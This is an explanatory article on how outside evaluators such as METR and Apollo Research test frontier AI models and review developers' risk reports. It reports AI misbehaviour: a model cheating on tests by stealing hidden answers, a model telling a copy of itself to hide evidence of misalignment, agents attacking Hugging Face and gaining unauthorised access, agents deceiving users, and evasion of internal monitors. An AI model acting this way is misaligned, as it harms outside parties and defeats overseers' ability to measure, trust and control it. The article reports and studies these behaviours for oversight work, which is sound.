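# Third-party AI evaluators in AI governance: the roles of METR, Apollo Research and similar organisations

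## What third-party evaluators are and how they arose

Third-party AI evaluators are outside organisations that test advanced AI models and assess the companies that build them. The best known are METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and Apollo Research, a company that began in London. Their work concerns frontier developers, the few companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) that build the most capable general-purpose models. An evaluator might test whether a model could carry out a cyberattack without human help, whether it would deceive its operators, or whether the developer's monitoring would catch such deception.

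A developer knows far more about its models than customers, researchers or regulators do. It holds the training data and test logs, sees how its staff use the models, and may run stronger models internally than any it has released. It also has products to sell and rivals to beat, which gives it reasons to report favourably on what it knows. An outside evaluator examines some of the hidden evidence, reaches its own view and reports it to people who cannot examine the evidence themselves. For its first Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and to unpublished information about how those companies used them, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

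Apollo Research argued for independent testing in a comment to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, which had asked for advice on AI testing in December 2023. Apollo argued that developers who know how the testers work may tune a model to pass, perhaps unintentionally, without removing the underlying danger. It said testers therefore need to keep their methods private, which is harder when they have social ties with the developer's staff. Apollo also cited the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where investigators found that significant assurance work had in effect passed to the manufacturer.

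The comparison partly supports Apollo, because it shows that self-certification can fail badly. But aviation also has a regulator that can ground an aircraft, and neither METR nor Apollo has any such power over a model. Independence can also make a test weaker, since the developer's own researchers know the model best and may draw out more of its abilities than outsiders with a few weeks and a restricted account.

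### What counts as an evaluation or an audit

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards prevent. Ability and tendency can differ. For example, a model may be able to write working attack code but hardly ever do so unasked. Apollo uses "red-teaming" to mean searching for a particular capability. One success shows that the model has the capability, but not how often it would appear in ordinary use. Benchmarking estimates that frequency over a certain range of inputs.

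An auditor checks a company's claims and practices against stated criteria, using evidence that the public cannot see. Evaluations are only one part of an audit. Assurance is the degree of justified confidence that an evaluation or audit gives to people who cannot see the evidence. A careful test can still provide little assurance if outsiders cannot learn which version of the model the testers had, or what the developer cut from their report.

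People use these words loosely, so it helps to ask who does the testing, who pays, and who picks the questions. Developers test their own models. OpenAI, for example, has a Preparedness team that develops its safety tests. Developers also pay outside groups to test their models, as Google DeepMind did in early 2024, when it had Gemini 1.5 Pro examined for several weeks. The groups designed their own methods but checked in regularly with Google's teams. They had black-box access, meaning they saw the model's outputs but not its internals. Governments also test models, through the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI). In an early case, Google DeepMind had given the UK institute limited pre-release access by 2024.

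An independent evaluator, unlike a paid tester, answers to someone other than the developer. METR's pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, is an example, and METR accepts no compensation for such work. The nearest thing to an audit is METR's October 2026 review of the misalignment chapter in Anthropic's August risk report. A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. But METR was judging an argument that Anthropic had framed, and there was no outside standard to apply. Apollo had already told NIST that "auditing" would probably come to mean something different for these models than for other AI products.

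Independent evaluators still depend heavily on developers' consent. METR lists 22 risk assessments and model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026, and labels 19 of them "Partnership". The three with no company involvement all concern DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download and test because their developers publish the weights. An evaluator needs the developer's permission to examine a closed model, at least before its public release. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October 2026 that experts have raised this as a concern about independence.

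### METR and Apollo Research

Beth Barnes started METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) in 2022, after three years as a researcher at OpenAI. She thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations. She also told TIME, for its article *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and expected to be more effective from outside. The project first ran as ARC Evals, inside the Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit. It announced in September 2023 that it would separate, and it took the name METR on 4 December 2023. Accounts that date METR to 2023 count from the separation.

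Barnes's team first studied whether a model could replicate itself by earning money, buying computing power and using it to run more copies. Barnes told TIME that they chose this question because testing for it needs less specialised knowledge than testing for help with biological weapons, and because people could not simply turn off an AI that acted fully independently. The remit has since grown, and METR now describes its subject as whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents, which are models given tools to carry out long tasks on a computer. It studies what agents can do, whether they might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain those actions.

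METR remains a nonprofit funded by donations. It takes no money from AI companies but uses large amounts of free computing credit from them. It had 20 employees in early 2024 and about 30 in April 2026, when The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* profiled it. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* gives the latest figure as around 35, citing Business Insider. Six employees now work inside Anthropic.

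Apollo Research was founded in 2023 and specialises in studying scheming, its word for an advanced AI covertly pursuing objectives that its developers did not intend. In 2024 it tested OpenAI's o1 model before release and published what Apollo's *About Apollo* describes as the first evidence that frontier models can scheme "in context", meaning when their situation gives them reason to. Besides testing models' behaviour, it has worked on interpretability, the study of their internal workings.

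Apollo began as a project under a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that takes legal responsibility for a new group and holds its money. It drew on philanthropic grants, including $2,178,700 recommended by Open Philanthropy (*Apollo Research General Support*). On 20 January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally required to pursue a stated public purpose as well as returns for its shareholders. It argued that demand for its research and evaluations was growing faster than a nonprofit could meet. It has raised money from venture investors and built a separate product team, which sells a tool for monitoring coding agents.

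To protect its purpose, Apollo reserved some board seats for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo. His was one of three seats at the time of the announcement, so he had a vote but not a majority. The company opened a San Francisco office by May 2026. It lists its staff without giving a total, but it is large enough to be placing a team of six inside OpenAI for four months.

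That placement is part of a group of agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November 2026 with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, describes them in detail. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for examining how AI models behave. Goodfire is an interpretability company whose researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models during training. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, reviews Anthropic's claims about chemical and biological weapons risk. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, joined METR in investigating how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, works on how auditors should examine frontier developers.

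### The 2023 pilots

Outside testing of this kind began in early 2023, when OpenAI and Anthropic gave ARC Evals access to versions of GPT-4 and Claude before release. ARC Evals tested whether agents built on these models could survive on their own. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) later set out the method. It defines "autonomous replication and adaptation" as the ability to acquire resources, make copies of oneself and adapt to new challenges met in the wild. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues gave language models simple tools and tested the resulting agents on twelve tasks relevant to this ability.

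The agents completed only the easiest tasks. The team concluded that casual users of these versions of GPT-4 or Claude were highly unlikely to come close to the threshold unless they could fine-tune the models (train them further for the purpose). It warned that the quality of the prompts and surrounding software significantly affected the results, and that there were many ways to improve its agents. ARC Evals called the work a pilot study when it released the report in August 2023.

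The public took ARC Evals' tests of GPT-4 and Claude for more than they were. ARC Evals had spoken of "public partnerships" with OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI had described ARC Evals' role in the GPT-4 system card (the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards). An episode in which an agent dealt with a worker on the casual-labour site TaskRabbit also drew more attention than the team had expected. ARC Evals, by then renamed METR, eventually published a clarification saying that it should not be considered to have "audited" either model and that the tests had not amounted to meaningful oversight.

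METR gave three reasons. It worked under non-disclosure agreements, so it had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would inform the decision to release. And its access was too limited for a proper evaluation. The GPT-4 testers could not fine-tune the model and never had the version that OpenAI released. OpenAI had acknowledged this in the system card, along with the fact that the final version had improvements relevant to the abilities being tested.

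When the team compared an early GPT-4 with the version OpenAI launched, the launched model completed three more of the twelve tasks. That difference is large enough that a reassuring result on the early version might not have held for the launched one.

In the same clarification, METR said it wanted formal arrangements with guaranteed access but did not have them. Whether it would grow into a third-party evaluator depended partly on whether governments would mandate access or prefer to do audits themselves, and on whether companies were keen. It also said its top priority was to develop the science of evaluation, which others could then use, and that it could succeed at this without being an auditor. METR had reason to be modest. Chris Painter, then its policy director and now its president, told TIME in 2024 that "the evals are not ready." The next assessment METR lists after the pilots,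 of OpenAI's GPT-4o, dates from August 2024, about 17 months later.

### From access to enforcement

METR's reasons for rejecting the word "audit" concern different stages of one process. For an outside assessment to change what a developer does, the evaluator first needs access, granted by the developer or required by law. The evaluator then carries out the assessment, and the findings must be published or at least reported to an authority. Someone must use them to make a decision, such as delaying a release or adding a safeguard, and someone must be able to enforce that decision if the developer resists. In 2023, evaluators had partial access, companies decided whether findings were published, and no decision formally depended on the results.

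In a November 2026 case, METR had deep access and spent months investigating how much AI systems were speeding up Anthropic's own research. It found that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing the research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR published that conclusion, but thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* recounts that Anthropic redacted parts of the report, including the analysis of what might slow the trend. METR told readers that the redactions covered some of the findings that had most informed its view of the risk, so readers can see only part of its reasoning.

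Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will respond to growing risks, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR compared the report with the policy and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. But the policy is Anthropic's own, and METR cannot make the company accept that reading or act on it. Only a regulator, a court or a contract could compel Anthropic to do so.

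## Testing models before release and reviewing developers' risk reports

An outside evaluator can run its own tests on a new model before release. It can also check whether the evidence supports the claims in the developer's risk report. METR has done both for the same company, sometimes within weeks of each other, and each has at times had to make up for weaknesses in the other.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

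METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a useful case because its main measurement failed and METR explained how. METR (2026) reports that it could send tasks to the final version of the model and to a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. In 2023, GPT-4's testers never had access to the final version of that model. METR could also read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI also provided a guide to setting up its Codex agent software and updated answers to a questionnaire from METR's Frontier Risk Report.

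METR then tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon. To do this, it runs the model on a set of software tasks, each with an estimate of how long a skilled person would need. Training a classifier takes about 45 minutes, for example, and training an image model that resists deliberately misleading inputs takes about four hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR records which tasks the model completes and estimates the human task length at which it would succeed half the time. A ten-hour horizon therefore refers to the time a person would need, not how long the model runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. A model with that horizon would fail half of its ten-hour tasks, so nobody could rely on it for them.

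GPT-5.6 Sol cheated too often for this to work. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment, or uses a strategy that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. It thought the wording of prompts and task instructions could also affect the rate.

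METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol an estimated time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted them as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours. Discarding them gave about 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Its upper bound is more than five years of full-time work, so the data don't establish a useful upper limit on the model's ability.

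The estimate could vary so much because METR has few long tasks. This version of the suite, which METR (2026) released in January, roughly doubled the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but only to 31 out of 228, and just five of those take 16 hours or more. A few attempts therefore have a large effect on the estimate for a strong model, and discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

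None of the three scoring rules is clearly right. Counting a stolen answer as a success may overstate a model's ability, and counting it as a failure may understate it, because the theft doesn't show whether the model could have done the work. Discarding the attempts would be fair if the model cheated at random, but it may cheat most on the tasks that are hardest to do honestly. The choice of rule also changes how models rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos, for which METR had estimated at least 16 hours. At 270 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be far ahead of both.

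METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. METR based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. The inference is reasonable, but the result is less independent than it looks because it rests partly on numbers from the company whose model METR was testing.

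METR's task had been much easier seven months earlier, in November 2025, when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. METR called the model a low-risk incremental improvement, and a time horizon at that level could support much of that conclusion.

METR focused on what GPT-5.6 Sol could do, because it thought the model's limited ability was still the more important barrier to a catastrophic loss of control. It also noted overt misbehaviour, including cheating and concealment, both in its own tests and in incidents that OpenAI shared. In some of those incidents, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what its developers intend).

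METR found this reassuring, reasoning that if OpenAI was detecting and reporting these tendencies, it would probably also detect worse ones, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR partly credited OpenAI's monitoring of internal use and its decision not to train against the chain of thought, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions.

The argument works only if worse misbehaviour would be about as easy to detect. A monitor that catches clumsy deception may miss careful deception, and METR said it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. It added that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot settle the matter, because that requires deep access to a company's internal systems. In October 2026 a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee reported on three weeks of attacks on OpenAI's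 internal monitoring. According to METR's *Updates*, they found new vulnerabilities. These findings make what the monitoring had caught less reassuring.

### Claude Opus 5.5

METR's next pre-release evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, had a narrower purpose (METR, 2026). METR assessed whether the model would now dramatically accelerate Anthropic's AI research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It did not try to assess the model's alignment or verify that Anthropic was complying with any threshold in its own policies.

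METR's evidence included tests on five tasks over ten business days. One was a constrained version of NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another used conceptual arguments, which people had rated, to test a kind of reasoning that coding tasks mostly leave out. METR drafted a summary for the system card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

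The same document, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), said that the company's internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI, and that findings from external testing were consistent with this. That consistency is weak support, because METR had not set out to check any threshold. As thezvi later recalled, the card also contained an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speedup, which could mean a speedup below or above 2-fold.

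### Testing for deception and sabotage

A time horizon doesn't measure whether a model would deceive its operators. To study that, testers have to build a situation in which the model has both a reason and an opportunity to misbehave. Apollo Research did this when it tested OpenAI's o1 for scheming before release in 2024. Government testers do similar work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK institute had models act as research assistants at a simulated frontier AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. A company that uses AI for such research could end up relying on a safeguard that its own model had secretly undermined.

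Souly and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. They had the full chain of thought for the Anthropic models but not for GPT-5. A spoiled experiment can look the same whether the model spoiled it deliberately or made a mistake. The chain of thought may help to tell the two apart, although a model does not necessarily write down everything that influences it. The team also measured how well the models could distinguish a test from real use, since a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

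Results from such a test apply most directly to the scenarios the testers thought of. A model that never sabotages a simulated safety project might still sabotage one if it had different tools, a longer assignment or a stronger reason. A developer that wants to claim that overall risk is low therefore has to combine behavioural tests with other evidence.

### Reviewing the developer's argument

The developer combines that evidence in a risk report. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight main claims. Anthropic argues, for instance, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that expected harm from the misalignment it knows about is low, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It supports this last claim with its experience of earlier models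 and of training processes designed to be adversarial, an examination of how it trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests.

A reviewer can assess the argument without repeating all of this work, by asking whether the evidence for each claim is good enough, whether the claims together support the conclusion, and what the developer left out. For example, earlier models may be a poor guide to a much more capable one. And if a model behaves well in alignment tests because it recognises them, the results are much weaker evidence, however carefully Anthropic ran the tests. Anthropic listed among the section's limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes. The reviewer then has to decide whether the rest of the argument could still hold if that were true.

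METR first reviewed a developer's risk report in October 2025. Anthropic had written a pilot report on "sabotage risk" from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, as practice for obligations it might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published a review by two of its own staff alongside METR's.

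For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, so METR could compare what the public would read with the full argument. Anthropic also claimed that its assessment would hold for future models within a stated scope. No test of Opus 4 or 4.1 could establish that directly, so a reviewer has to judge the claim from Anthropic's reasoning.

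In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the corresponding report for Claude Opus 4.6 and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the alignment assessment was sensitive enough to find problems. METR thought the model's ability to recognise tests might have weakened the results. It also knew of some minor misaligned behaviour the assessment had missed, and inferred that there might be more. It recommended investigating both test recognition and disguised misaligned reasoning more deeply.

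METR (2026) used Anthropic's documents, external research, its own measurement of the model's time horizon and preliminary results from several unreleased evaluations. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It is sensible to use that record of public use as evidence, but nobody has it when deciding whether to release a model.

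In its sharpest criticism, METR (2026) said in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. Anthropic had cited an internal survey about model use, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative, an error that matters more in a small sample.

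METR also found a gap in the argument. Anthropic had concentrated on full automation of AI research, but METR objected that AI might speed up the research substantially before it could take over the whole job, which could also contribute to the danger. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. Although it rejected Anthropic's case, it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field.

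In both March and May, METR published one review of the document it originally received and another that took account of Anthropic's revisions. It recommended that people read the original review. This seems a good practice, because otherwise a developer could fix the faults a reviewer found, and the public would see only the corrected report and a favourable review, without knowing how weak the first version had been.

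The August report led to two reviews with very different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge only what Anthropic had chosen to write down. They called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing the text.

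METR's staff saw far more material for the automated-research section. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, and also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. But METR published its review on 5 November, almost four months after the date it assessed, so any warning it gave came late.

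The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), went beyond checking Anthropic's argument and produced the estimate of a roughly twofold speedup. The estimate was based partly on benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. Human researchers still controlled the process, and much of the speedup came from their use of AI as an assistant. In May, METR had accused Anthropic of overlooking this kind of partial acceleration.

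METR also gathered staff opinion through informal polls and interviews. Employees who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would be without AI. METR's criticism of Anthropic's survey also applies to these reports, and a literal twelvefold gain in research output is hard to reconcile with a model family improving at twice its former rate. The benchmark trend is the better evidence, though it too depends on Anthropic, which supplied the scores and designed the index that combines them.

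### Redactions and reliance on the developer

For the two documents of 5 November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was removed. These disclosures are useful because the length of a redaction doesn't show how much it affects the argument. In the spring, METR had no specific redactions to judge in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, and it did not review Anthropic's decision to leave out other non-public evidence.

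In November METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but redactions covered more than half of its most informative evidence. It published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining exactly what drove the speedup would give other developers a roadmap, and he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His concern is serious because publishing the methods could worsen the risk METR was studying. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement of evidence that came mostly from Anthropic.

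Testing is less exposed to this problem. METR chooses the tasks and sees the model's answers, so a developer can't shape the result simply by writing a persuasive report. Its own testing let METR accept the conclusion of Anthropic's February report after finding the report's evidence inadequate. In the GPT-5.6 Sol case, however, METR's test broke down and it relied on the developer's figures. Neither testing nor report review would reliably expose a company determined to mislead. The company could give testers a weaker version of a model or leave a damaging incident out of the file it gave a reviewer.

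Testing also covers fewer models. A pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 could not directly measure the stronger models that Anthropic was keeping for internal use. thezvi notes that including the latest internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. METR argued in January 2025 that AI models can be dangerous before public deployment, so pre-deployment testing is not an adequate framework for managing the risk. The November findings strengthen that argument, because the models most involved in speeding up Anthropic's research had not been released.

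Evaluators may rely even more on internal evidence as models improve. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported on METR's tests of public models and concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Longer tasks would help, but building them and timing people on them is expensive, and a model that cheats can still spoil the results. If outside tests become less informative, evaluators will need more evidence that only the developer has, such as records of internal use and scores for unreleased models.

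## Assessing whole companies and investigating incidents

METR argued in January 2025 that a powerful AI model can harm the public while it is still inside the company that built it. Someone could steal the model, employees could secretly misuse it, or it could pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to computers the company doesn't control. A test just before release could come too late to prevent such harm. That timing works better for cars, toys and medicines, where the danger roughly begins with release because the main risk falls on the people who use the product.

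METR pointed out that theft remains a risk as long as the company holds the weights, even if it stops using the model. It therefore wanted developers to forecast what their next models would be able to do, and to test for dangerous capabilities before staff began using a model widely. It also asked for stronger security, monitoring of internal use, and disclosure of dangerous capabilities even in models the public had never seen. It still supported pre-deployment testing, which it thought was probably necessary to prevent harms such as cybercrime by outsiders.

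Much of this was a prediction in early 2025, and the incidents of 2026 bear out part of it. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined how OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face that July. They estimated that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that, according to OpenAI, was never intended for production. A test tied to public release would not have covered that model. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. One involved an internal research model, and all four happened during cybersecurity tests that Anthropic regularly runs before release, so the testing itself caused the harm. Anthropic also acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had not warned it of misalignment this severe.

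These incidents provide little evidence about theft or misuse by employees, and they don't show that release testing is useless. The other 5% or so of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had tested in June and found to cheat unusually often. The July attack grew out of attempts to cheat on a test, so METR had already seen the tendency behind it. But testing how one agent handles one task reveals little about what hundreds of agents will do together, or whether the company will notice.

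### The Frontier Risk Report

METR assessed companies rather than individual models for its first *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and the assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about what those models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its capabilities were advancing. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose before it wrote the public report, released in May.

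METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means, motive and opportunity.

METR assessed the agents' means using six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack its own infrastructure. It found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

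To assess motive, METR looked mainly at what agents had already done. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The incidents came from METR's own tests, private reports by the companies, and public documents such as system cards. METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment or to benchmarks of what models tend to do. Agents often deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish a hard task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

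Opportunity depended on the companies' safeguards, which METR found varied in quality. Evaluators have also directly tested the internal monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from a company actively investigating, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

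The Hugging Face attack, two months after publication, makes that warning look reasonable, though it was not quite the event METR had described. OpenAI had launched the agents for a test, but had not permitted them to communicate with one another or attack another company. The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. In May, METR had been reassuring about what agents could get away with once a company was looking for them, but less so about the time before that.

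An assessment like this can be repeated on a schedule, regardless of what a company is releasing. METR considers this a much more promising way to assess misalignment than a report on one model at its public release, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. A drawback is that the assessor needs several rival companies to cooperate at once, and METR made concessions to get that cooperation.

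### The terms of the pilot

The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole. This was an improvement on some earlier evaluation reports, which METR had to submit for review and approval. A week before the planned publication, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy, then made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

Even so, METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Any company could withdraw, for any reason, before it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not have told the public. A company that expected embarrassing findings would have had the most reason to leave. Four companies stayed to the end, but under these terms readers cannot tell whether any others started.

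Companies could also redact facts about themselves or have METR present them anonymously. METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It did not tell readers about the removal of some interesting details that supported its main claims. METR's statement that no other important information was missing therefore reflects its judgement of what was important, and doesn't show how much the companies removed.

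METR admitted that its need for good working relationships had affected its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the overall assessment, which seems like ordinary caution. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which was a greater loss to readers, because if monitoring varies in quality, a customer or regulator will want to know which company has the weak system. METR stood by its conclusions but said future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public.

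For its later study of the pace of research at Anthropic, METR at least had the right to tell readers whether its findings depended on redacted material. It also had more time and worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

### METR's proposal for investigating incidents

Periodic assessments cover how a company normally works, but after a serious incident people also need to know what happened, why, and whether it could happen again. On 28 July 2026, about two weeks after the Hugging Face attack ended, METR published a proposal for AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents acted against human intentions, and to investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them closely.

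The Decoder divides METR's questions into two groups. The first concerns the agents' behaviour. Investigators would establish which models were involved, which safeguards were running, and how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident. They would also ask whether the agents tried to deceive people, whether copies of a model colluded, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

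The second group concerns causes. Investigators would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs that rewarded it, find out whether it appeared suddenly, and judge whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause. These answers matter most for future models, because a developer can close the security hole its agents used in one attack and still keep training models to look for another.

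METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts or copies of the environments the agents had worked in, and interviews with staff. They would use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar episodes. For the most thorough inquiries, METR suggested ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes.

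An investigation on this scale could take weeks or months, but METR suggested that narrower first inquiries could give the public and others the basic facts sooner. It also set out how investigators should share their findings. The next month's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack showed what one company would agree to in practice.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

OpenAI agreed to an investigation on 29 July, the day after METR published its proposal. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, who was working under contract to METR. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice in August to look at more data and run more experiments, which brought the total to six days. They used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and published their report on 26 August.

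OpenAI set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July, but the inquiry covered neither matter.

The investigators asked which models took part, what instructions the agents had received, what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added a seventh question, whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour.

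Wijk and colleagues listed three subjects from METR's proposal that the inquiry did not examine: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had arisen in training and could be corrected by OpenAI. Its scope also excluded how effective OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were. The inquiry covered most of the proposal's questions about behaviour but very little about causes.

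#### What the investigators saw

The investigators had good access to records. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and a copy of the agents' main message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

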